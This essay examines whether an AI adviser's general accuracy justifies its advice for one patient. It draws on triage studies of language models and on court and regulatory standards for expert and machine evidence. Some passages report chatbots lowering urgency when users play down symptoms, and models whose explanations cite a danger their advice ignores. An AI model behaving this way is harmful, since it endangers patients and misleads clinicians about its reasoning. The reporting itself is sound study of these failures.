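Suppose that another invented patient, Joan, has exactly the same record as Ruth. Joan never had radiotherapy, and neither record mentions it. Let x be the record and u everything else about the patient. It is then possible to prove that no automatic check on the record can tell the doctor which of the two needs a scan:

1. The AI adviser calculates its advice from x. Ruth and Joan have the same x, so they get the same advice.
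2. The check also calculates its warning from x. It may use the training data, but these are the same for both women. It may use the outputs of other models, but those models also start from x. So Ruth and Joan get the same warning, or neither gets one.
3. The correct advice depends on u. Ruth needs a scan and Joan does not.
4. The advice is therefore wrong for one of them, and the check can't show which.

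The proof does not depend on how sophisticated the model is or how many patients it was trained on. Conformal prediction also works from x, so it would give both women the same range. A language model may choose its words partly at random and so give the two women different answers, but each woman would have had the same probability of getting each answer.

A check could still flag Ruth's case if it warned about everyone with the same record. But if 20 of 10,000 women with that record had received radiotherapy, 9,980 of the warnings would be false, and doctors would soon ignore them.

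In practice, long medical records are rarely identical, and they may contain traces of something nobody wrote down directly. If Ruth's file contained yearly appointment letters from a cancer clinic, a model might learn to associate such letters with heart disease. The proof applies only to the part of u that left no trace in x.

Doctors face the same limit if they see only the record. A doctor who talks to Ruth or orders a scan can get past it, because her answers or the image are new information. An AI adviser that asks her questions might get past it too.

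### A list without an end

One objection to demanding assurance is that the list of possible factors never ends. A doctor who had ruled out radiotherapy as a factor would still have to consider rare infections, unusual diets, poisons in the water supply and so on, and could never advise anyone.

This objection is decisive against the strict version. It is much less of a problem for the known-factors version, because medicine has identified a limited number of factors that could raise Ruth's risk by two-thirds. Combinations of smaller factors make the list longer, but developers can work through them with a computer.

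The search version needs a stopping point. Habli and colleagues say that safety engineers expect more detailed arguments and evidence when a system and its setting are more critical, new and uncertain. This is sensible but vague, and experience can make it more precise. If doctors have thoroughly reviewed 300 patients like Ruth and found no new factor that would have changed the advice, they can be 95% confident that such a review would find one in fewer than about 1% of similar patients. They would learn nothing about factors the review could not have found.

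### A double standard

Another objection is that we don't demand this assurance from people. We accept a cardiologist's advice without asking her to prove that she has considered every relevant factor. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) go further in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, arguing that it can be right to use a medical AI system that is somewhat less accurate than the best clinician reasonably available.

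One of their reasons is cost. If a system does nearly as well for much less money, a health service can use the savings to help other patients. They cite an estimate that replacing human practitioners with AI in diabetic screening in Singapore could save about $15 million a year by 2050 without losing accuracy. Their other reason is speed, because a less accurate system might still save more lives if it detected a deadly disease earlier.

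The argument applies only if the savings produce a larger medical benefit elsewhere. Even then, some trades may be unjust, however large the total benefit. For example, a hospital might accept more errors in diagnosing stomach cancer to pay for better treatment of broken ankles. Many philosophers would object to making a few people's cancer more dangerous to give many others a small benefit.

Mainz and colleagues define accuracy as the share of all predictions that are correct. Someone can accept lower accuracy in this sense and still want to check a particular case. Two systems could both be right for 95% of patients, with one making its mistakes more or less at random and the other making many of them with cancer survivors, whom a doctor could identify with one question. The second system might be an excellent choice because it is cheap and fast, and asking the question would add little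 cost or time.

There is also a reason to ask more of an AI system's developers than of each doctor. Kaas and Habli point out that developers can copy a system to many places, so a quirk in its design affects whole groups of people. Suppose 2,000 survivors of childhood cancer see different doctors, and half of the doctors remember to ask about radiotherapy. About 1,000 survivors will get advice that ignores it. If all the doctors instead rely on a tool with no input for radiotherapy and ask nothing further, all 2,000 survivors will get such advice. On the other hand, developers can correct the tool for everyone by adding one input, which is easier than getting 2,000 doctors to remember the question.

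This supports a stricter standard for whoever designs the tool and lists the factors. It does not show that a doctor who uses the tool should have to investigate Ruth more thoroughly than one who estimates her risk unaided. Both doctors should ask about anything likely to change the advice.

### The cost of checking

Searching for omitted factors takes time, and in an emergency the delay can do more harm than an omitted factor would. Suppose an extra hour of checking would reveal a decisive factor in 1 of every 500 patients, but the delay would kill 1 in 100. Checking 1,000 patients would save at most 2 and kill 10. The doctor should then act on the advice and check later. Ruth's tool predicts her risk over ten years, so she can safely wait a week while her doctor requests old hospital records.

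If doctors spent one minute asking each of 10,000 women about radiotherapy, they would take about 167 hours to find the 8 women whose notes omitted it, or about 21 hours for each. A waiting-room form could cover radiotherapy and other known factors with much less effort. Developers could help by publishing a list of the factors their tool leaves out, with an estimate of how much each one changes the risk. Doctors could then save longer, more open questioning for patients who are close to a threshold or whose treatment would be hard to reverse.

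## Whether the system was told what matters and used it

Ruth's risk tool has no input for radiotherapy, but her doctor can mention it to a language model, which has probably learned from its training text how radiotherapy affects the heart. A doctor can therefore give a language model a broken-leg fact, even one missing from the patient's record, like the radiotherapy that distinguishes Ruth from Joan.

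For the advice to improve, someone has to report the fact or the model has to ask for it, and the model then has to change its advice correctly. Suppose 100 patients each have a decisive fact in their history, and 50 of them mention it without prompting. The model asks half of the others about it, and 20 of those 25 answer correctly, so the model has the fact in 70 cases. If it uses the fact correctly 90% of the time, 63 patients get good advice. Using the fact correctly every time would raise that number to 70. Asking all 50 patients who hadn't mentioned the fact would instead raise it to 81, with the same rates of correct answers and correct use.

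### What people tell a model

Bean and colleagues tested what happens when members of the public consult a language model, in a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors. Ranji reports in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the participants had to decide whether and how to seek care, for example by going to an emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a language model or whatever other sources they would normally use. Adlam reports in *LLM chatbots look smart in tests* that the models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+.

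The models identified the correct condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, according to Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. The models evidently had the medical knowledge, but most participants did not benefit from it.

Omitted facts explain only part of this gap of at least 60 percentage points. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models also sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. Ranji adds that some people misinterpreted the model's reply, and that the models sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or gave different answers to similar descriptions.

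The participants were also only playing patients. They had the facts in writing and could have copied them out, which a real patient can't do. But someone who is really ill can notice more than a short scenario contains, and has a stronger reason to describe it carefully. All three models date from 2024, and a newer model might do better by asking for details that people leave out.

### Whether the model asks

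Doctors don't rely on patients to volunteer everything that matters. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new patients at an outpatient clinic. In 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor reached from the referral letter and an interview, before any examination or tests, matched the one finally accepted.

In *MediQ* (2024), Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues built an early test of whether language models can conduct such an interview. They took medical examination questions and 140 dermatology cases, and gave the model only each patient's age, gender and main complaint. The model had to ask a simulated patient for the rest of the record. According to Yang and Wu's *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), the main result was that simply telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. Companies have since replaced those models several times.

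Yang and Wu tested three recent models, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the facts about each of 50 computer-generated patients, which made 200 situations. In each situation the model could name a diagnosis, request one more fact or refer the patient to a clinician. They did not tell the model how much information was missing.

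At least two models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. Qwen asked for more facts 80% of the time when it had a quarter of them, and still asked half of the time when it had them all. Gemini named a diagnosis in 92% of situations once it had three-quarters of the facts, and GPT referred patients to a clinician more often than Gemini did.

Yang and Wu also tested whether Qwen's questions were good. In 105 situations, they compared giving Qwen the fact it had requested with giving it a random fact it had not seen. Qwen then made a correct diagnosis 44% of the time with the requested fact and 38% of the time with the random one, a difference that chance could explain. It named a diagnosis more often after receiving the requested fact (68% against 57%), but the diagnoses it named were no more likely to be correct.

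Having the option to ask did not clearly help Qwen either. Without it, Qwen made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and declined to answer in the other 63 situations. With it, the figures work out at 78 correct and 30 wrong. Part of the drop in correct diagnoses comes from the scoring, because Yang and Wu counted a case as undecided when Qwen asked for more facts and none were left. They also allowed only one question per patient, far fewer than a doctor would ask.

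Hua and colleagues studied the start of conversations, when a patient's first message may be vague or suggest something harmless. On 28 July 2026 they tested three models, OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on four such cases. In one, the patient first reports throwing up and says it may be food poisoning. The patient later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection. Together with the vomiting, this suggests diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

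In 9 of the 12 first replies, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. Hua and colleagues then added an instruction to ask first about whatever was most likely to change the urgency. With that instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about other medical conditions.

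These patients followed a script and eventually revealed the diabetes whatever the model did. In further runs, another language model played the patient and gave medical information only when asked, until a scripted message revealed the danger. Before that message, the patient revealed the diabetes in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. In another case, a patient with a sore calf had recently been on a long car journey, which raises the risk of a blood clot. The patient revealed the journey in all six runs, perhaps because it is standard to ask about recent travel when someone has a painful calf.

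The study used four cases, with one run for each combination and no doctors for comparison, so it cannot show how often current models miss a decisive fact. It does show that a model given a general instruction to ask questions can still fail to ask the right one. A model advising Ruth about her cholesterol would have to think of asking about childhood cancer, which is less obvious than asking a vomiting patient about diabetes.

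### Whether the advice changes correctly

Once the scripted patients in Hua and colleagues' study mentioned the skipped insulin or the swollen calf, all three models recognised the danger and recommended more urgent care. This is good evidence that current models can use a clear warning sign, even when a patient mentions it late and in misspelled everyday language. But in another case, a 60-year-old man with stomach pain wrote that he was going to drink and sleep, and the OpenAI model wrongly took him to mean water.

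Tests of triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care, have had more mixed results. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions. The next month Ramaswamy and colleagues published what Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. It also recommended too much care in 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home (*CARE-Bench*, 2026), so telling everyone to seek care sooner would not have solved the problem.

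Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the figure for emergencies comes from 64 answers about only four cases, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis. The asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 errors. In the test, the model also had to choose one of four letters and was not allowed to ask questions.

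Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health, and all three companies have since released newer models. The cases come in pairs, one with measurements such as laboratory results and one with the symptoms alone, so comparing the two shows what happens when a model receives decisive facts. The researchers also rewrote the cases in a patient's own style, and the table shows how many answers to these versions sent the patient to an emergency department immediately.

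| Case | Answer in the model's own words | Answer as a single letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

(Two language models graded the answers in words, and some cells have two numbers because the graders disagreed.)

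Adding the measurements made the advice more urgent in both illnesses, as it should have. But in some cases, changing only the form of the answer had an effect of similar size. The answers in words that graders marked as not urgent enough all still told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two. A typical reply about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their blood sugar immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't take one. A doctor who reviewed two such answers considered them appropriate and safe.

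Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues stopped each conversation after one reply, so they could not see what the models would have advised after the patient answered. A test that scores only the first reply can therefore count a sensible request for information as a failure.

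Advice should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' borderline cases, the odds of a change in ChatGPT Health's recommendation were 11.7 times as high when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, with a wide margin of error (3.7 to 36.6). The change was usually towards less urgent care. A relative's opinion can be weak evidence, since the relative may have seen the patient, but it should seldom outweigh the symptoms.

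*SIM-UT* (2026) found a similar weakness in triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine. In simulated conversations, the chatbots at first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. When the user then played down the symptoms without adding any medical facts, the chatbots lowered the urgency and closed the conversation. User ratings are unlikely to expose this problem because people tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

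The order in which facts arrive may matter too. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) studied triage cases that unfold in stages, and concluded that models hold on to the patient's main complaint and fail to combine it with later evidence. This could harm a patient like Ruth, whose main complaint is unrelated to her radiotherapy. But none of these experiments tested a fact quite like her radiotherapy, which happened long ago, causes no symptoms and raises a long-term risk.

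### Whether stated reasons show what a model used

Unlike a risk score, a language model can explain its advice. If it recommends a scan and gives Ruth's radiotherapy as the reason, her doctor will naturally conclude that the radiotherapy affected the recommendation. That conclusion is reasonable if the model's explanations and advice tend to change together.

AI systems sometimes use the important facts they are given. In Hua and colleagues' conversations, the models named ketoacidosis as a possibility and made their advice more urgent after the skipped insulin was mentioned. Many of the answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected also included a fact that would change the advice, such as a blood sugar reading above 250. A user can report a reading of 300 in the next message to see whether the advice changes.

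But a model can also mention a danger without acting on it. DHInsights (2026) describes a case from the ChatGPT Health study in which the patient's symptoms suggested early respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation but then advised the patient to wait. A doctor who looked only for a mention of the breathing problem would have wrongly concluded that the system had properly accounted for it.

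A model's written advice can also differ from the option it selects in a multiple-choice question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran one asthma case 25 times in each of these formats. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 written answers but chose it only 4 times in the multiple-choice format. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 25 and 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 chose emergency care every time in both formats.

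A related study examined Gemma 3 and Qwen3-8B, smaller models whose internal workings are open to inspection. Fraile Navarro and colleagues report that internal features associated with medical concepts were active while the model processed the case, whichever form of answer it had to give, but inactive when it chose a letter. This suggests that a model can represent a medical fact that then has little influence on its choice, though larger models may work differently.

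An explanation could also leave out something that did affect the advice, such as a relative's reassurance. A more direct check is to change a fact and see whether the advice changes. Ruth's doctor could ask the model the same question 20 times with the radiotherapy in the notes and 20 times without it, starting a new conversation each time. If the model recommended a scan in 18 of the 20 answers with the radiotherapy and 3 of the 20 without it, the radiotherapy would clearly be affecting the advice. If the numbers were 11 and 9, the difference could easily be due to chance, even if the explanations mentioned the radiotherapy.

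The doctor could then replace the radiotherapy with something harmless, such as having had tonsils removed as a child. If the model still recommended a scan in 17 of 20 answers, it would seem to be reacting to any mention of childhood treatment. This kind of test works without access to the model's internal workings, but someone has to suspect which fact matters, and the test cannot show whether the model gave that fact the right weight. A busy doctor would not run it for each patient, but developers could run it in advance for a long list of known factors.

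### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

A language model can also check a clinician's notes for gaps. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the clinical officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinical officer has to acknowledge a red signal before continuing.

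Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda gave the tool to about half of the clinical officers, chosen at random within each clinic. Independent doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinical officers had used the tool. Clinical officers with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, or about one fewer error for every 11 visits. They also made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

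The reduction in history errors is the result most relevant to omitted factors, but it may overstate the benefit to patients. The doctors judged each visit from the written record, and a tool that points out gaps in the notes may lead clinical officers to record more of what they would have asked anyway. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

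Penda also had to limit how much missing information the tool flagged. In early tests it gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The requests were not unreasonable, but meeting them all would have required clinical officers to change how they worked too much. Penda kept the red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, and made the threshold for history more lenient. It also stopped the tool from prompting for history that its clinics did not routinely collect, which might well include childhood radiotherapy.

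A larger test of the effect on patients followed between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the estimated odds of failure were slightly lower with the tool (an odds ratio of 0.77), but this was compatible with no effect.

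Clinical officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. This may not have affected the main result because treatment seldom failed in either group. Agweyu and colleagues mention an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions. A 14-day follow-up would also miss most of the harm from omitting a factor like Ruth's radiotherapy.

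The trial shows that even good advice may not change what a clinician does. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's responses that came with red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in about 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

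Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, and more capable models came out soon afterwards. Agweyu and colleagues present their results as a measure of one model at one time, and they expect newer versions to reason better. A better model might give more accurate alerts, but its usefulness would still depend on what the clinical officer typed and whether they acted on its advice.

Michigan Public (2026) reports a visit where this cooperation seems to have worked. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, which can be a sign of a heart defect. The tool could not have detected the whoosh, so it depended on her examination. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her and says that on any other day she would have missed the problem and sent the child home. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect and started treatment. One story can't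 show how often this happens.

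## How courts and regulators test advice on a particular case

Long before AI advisers existed, judges had to decide when general science supports a conclusion about one person. Their rules, like newer ones for medical software and automated decisions, treat whether a method is sound and whether it was soundly applied in a particular case as separate questions. None of the rules discussed here requires proof that the advice accounts for every relevant factor. They leave it to someone else, such as the opposing party, a judge, a doctor or the person concerned, to look for anything missing.

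### Reliable methods and reliable application

In US federal courts, the judge decides under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion. The side that offers the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods;
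- (d) the opinion reflects "a reliable application of the principles and methods to the facts of the case".

Rule 702(c) tests an expert's method, roughly premise 1 of the four-step argument, and Rule 702(d) tests how the expert applied it, roughly premise 2. An expert can pass (c) and fail (d). In 2023 the rule-makers reworded (d) and wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh.

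In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court had already considered a failed attempt to apply research to a particular case. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer at 37 after working with transformer fluid that contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. His experts relied partly on a study in which infant mice developed tumours after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. Joiner was an adult, his exposure was far smaller, and he had a different type of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of workers, but none supported the conclusion that PCBs had caused his illness.

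The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". An expert cannot close the gap by asserting that the studies apply. The same objection could apply to an AI adviser that gives a figure for a patient when nobody can explain why the data behind it apply to her.

Under the official note to the 2000 version of Rule 702, judges should consider whether an expert has adequately accounted for "obvious alternative explanations", although the rule itself does not mention omitted factors. The expert does not have to rule out every possible cause.

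The Supreme Court took a similar view of statistical models in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a case about unequal pay for Black employees of a public agency in North Carolina. The employees' statistical analysis allowed for education, length of service and job title, but not for every other factor that might affect pay. All the justices agreed that leaving out a variable normally makes such an analysis less persuasive rather than inadmissible, although some analyses might be too incomplete to use. To defeat the analysis, an employer had to show that including the missing factors would make a difference, not just that many factors affect pay.

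This is close to the known-factors version of the demand for assurance, except that the opponent has to find the factor. This can work well in a trial, because the opponent has a strong motive to look and usually has a lawyer. A patient seldom has anyone whose job is to argue against the advice.

### General and specific causation

In lawsuits over toxic injuries, American courts require the claimant to prove both general and specific causation. General causation means that the substance can cause the disease. Specific causation means that it caused this person's disease.

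Brian Milward, a pipefitter and refrigeration technician, was diagnosed with a rare leukaemia called APL and blamed benzene in the products he had used. In 2011 a federal appeals court allowed his expert to testify that benzene can cause APL. Five years later, in *Milward v. Rust-Oleum*, the same court upheld a decision to exclude the doctor who was to testify that benzene had caused Milward's APL.

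She had used two kinds of argument that courts often accept. One relied on studies comparing people exposed to benzene with people who were not. Suppose that in such a study 10 of 1,000 unexposed workers develop a disease, compared with 25 of 1,000 exposed workers. The relative risk, RR, is 2.5. If the groups are otherwise alike, exposure accounts for about 15 of the 25 cases, and the probability that it caused any one of them is:

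(RR − 1) ÷ RR = 1.5 ÷ 2.5 = 60%

The result is above 50% whenever the relative risk is above 2, so some courts look for studies in which exposure at least doubles the risk. The calculation can understate the probability if exposure also brings forward disease that would have occurred later anyway. It also depends on the reference class, because a worker with an inherited tendency to the disease might have a very different probability from the average exposed worker. In Milward's case, the studies conflicted, and the doctor said she could not assess the conflict.

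Her other argument was a differential diagnosis, in which a doctor lists the possible causes of an illness and rules them out until one is left. She had ruled out other known causes, such as obesity and smoking. But about 70% to 80% of APL cases have no known cause, and she had no sound basis for ruling out an unknown cause in Milward's case, so ruling out the known causes did not make benzene the likely explanation.

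Differential diagnosis comes closest of these legal tests to checking whether anything relevant was left out. It tests how science is applied to one person, and *Milward* shows that the court will not always accept a list of known factors as complete. But the court could conclude this only because researchers already knew how often APL has no known cause, and for many illnesses nobody knows how much is missing from the list.

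### From groups to individuals

In *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony* (2014), the legal scholars David Faigman, John Monahan and Christopher Slobogin describe this as a general problem, because scientists usually study groups while courts have to decide individual cases. They propose that judges distinguish expert evidence that describes a general finding, which they call framework evidence, from diagnostic evidence, which applies the finding to the person before the court.

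Psychologists have found, for example, that eyewitnesses identify strangers of another race less accurately than strangers of their own. An expert who tells the jury this gives framework evidence, while one who says that a particular witness picked the wrong man gives diagnostic evidence. Diagnostic evidence also requires skill at telling mistaken witnesses from accurate ones, and studies can support the general finding without showing that anyone has this skill. Faigman and his co-authors therefore want different admissibility tests for the two kinds of evidence. In some cases an expert should give the framework and leave the jury to apply it.

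An AI adviser normally gives only the diagnostic part. Ruth's tool reports her 12% without describing the research behind it. That figure is in one respect better than an expert's personal opinion, because researchers have tested the tool's output against patients' outcomes. But good results for a group don't settle whether the figure fits Ruth. Philosophers question the same inference from group to individual when they discuss purely statistical evidence.

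Even when a judge admits an expert's opinion, the jury does not have to adopt it. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes two ways to defer to an expert. Under strong deference, which Zagzebski defends, the expert's judgment replaces the listener's own. Under weak deference, the listener treats the opinion as evidence and gives it more weight when there are better reasons to think the expert's conclusions are usually true. Ward argues that only weak deference is suitable in court, because a verdict needs reasons that can be given in public.

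He illustrates the danger with *R v Dallagher*, an English murder case. A witness who claimed expertise in ear prints said he was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left a mark on the victim's window. Ear-print comparison had not been adequately tested at the time, but the judge told the jury that they could convict on the witness's evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, and the prosecution dropped the case after tests showed that DNA in the mark was not Dallagher's.

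Ward also points out that an expert may be more likely than a juror to be right, but still not likely enough. If an expert's opinion has a 60% chance of being correct and a juror's guess has a 30% chance, the opinion is better, but it would still be a poor reason to convict someone. So a better track record than the alternative does not always justify acting, and how good the record has to be depends on the decision.

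### Machine output without an expert

Rule 702 applies when an expert witness relies on an AI system, but it does not clearly apply when someone else reports the output. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. A technician might likewise present a facial recognition match without knowing how the program works.

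The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version, quoted in Law360, covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness. A court could admit such evidence only if it met the requirements of Rule 702(a) to (d). The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, and National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives thermometers and scales as examples.

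The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Supporters included the American College of Trial Lawyers, which argued that AI output often functions like expert testimony and should meet the same standards. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that some litigators warned that judges were accepting AI evidence at face value.

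The US Department of Justice thought proposed Rule 707 would serve little purpose because existing rules already covered the relevant evidence. The National Law Review reports that the American Association for Justice, a bar association, feared that the wording would catch routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts they would need. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) supported the rule's aim but argued that the text would let in more unreliable evidence. In testimony collected by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one critic wanted separate standards for machines, so that judges would not have to adapt terms designed for human experts.

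The committee revised the draft in May 2026. According to Furman, the new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence. The party offering the output must still meet Rule 702's four requirements, and must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, the court may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side must also get reasonable notice so that it has a fair opportunity to respond.

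The draft's explanatory note suggests that a judge consider whether the training data represent the population involved well enough to give an accurate output for it, and whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. Both points bear directly on the particular case. The note also mentions independent evaluation, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and how much the opposing party has been told about how the system works.

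According to the note, a judge should usually find a system's method unproven if nobody can explain how it reached its result. But the party offering the output may overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the error rate is low. The draft thus leaves room for the reliabilist view that a good track record can make up for opacity.

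Suppose Ruth has a heart attack and sues her clinic for not ordering a scan. The clinic offers the printed figure of 12% to show that her risk was low. The clinic could probably show that the tool had been validated on women of her age in similar clinics, and a judge who looked only at that would admit the figure. But Ruth's lawyer would have received notice, and would have good reason to point out that the tool has no input for radiotherapy. The judge might then exclude the figure because the tool had not been reliably applied to her, or admit it and let the jury decide how much weight to give it.

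So under Rule 707, as under Rule 702, a court would test both the system and its application to the case. The clinic would not have to prove that nothing relevant was missing. The note also says that the opponent is in a weaker position against a machine than against a human expert, because a lawyer can't cross-examine a machine. It recommends that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

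Rule 707 is not in force. In May 2026, the committee decided not to seek a second round of comments until it had heard from technical specialists. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. When the specialists met the committee on 15 October, they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider project on AI rules.

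### A risk score at sentencing

Rule 702 and its state equivalents generally do not apply at sentencing, where judges may consider a wider range of information. A defendant who objects to a risk score at sentencing has to rely on the constitutional right to due process, as Eric Loomis did in *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 2016).

Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors also linked him to a drive-by shooting, but he denied taking part. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that compares data about other offenders with a person's history and answers to questions. It rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

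Loomis argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy because the company kept its method secret. He also argued that a score based on group data violated his right to an individual sentence. The court rejected his appeal. It noted that he could verify many of the answers and public records used as inputs, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. However, it said that using the score as the determining factor in a sentence would raise due process problems.

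The court also set limits on future use. Judges may not use COMPAS scores to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. A report that includes the scores must carry written warnings, including:

- the company's secrecy prevents anyone from learning how the tool weighs factors or calculates risk;
- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
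- the tool uses a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies suggest that it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

The warning about groups is correct if it means that the score does not reveal a hidden fact about the defendant. It would mislead judges who took it to mean that group data are irrelevant to him. Dawid's exchangeability condition implies that a group's rate is a reasonable starting point until someone learns something that sets the defendant apart from the group.

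The court expected judges to look for such facts. It cited guidance that staff should disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances to which the tool is "not sensitive". Under this guidance, it is normal for the tool to omit relevant factors. But a judge cannot tell from the 10% figure when to disagree with the tool, and most judges in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

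*Loomis* therefore mainly tests how a judge uses a score. The court relied on warnings and on the judge's discretion. It did not require a local validation study before allowing COMPAS, or require the state to show that the score was right for Loomis. Someone who reads the warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not which fact about this defendant might make it wrong.

### Software that a doctor can review

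American law on medical software gives doctors a similar task. In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support (software that helps professionals make decisions about patients) from the definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. The agency's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dates from January 2026 and replaced a 2022 version.

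The software must meet four conditions in the statute:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as facts from a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and does not advise patients directly.
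4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software in deciding about an individual patient.

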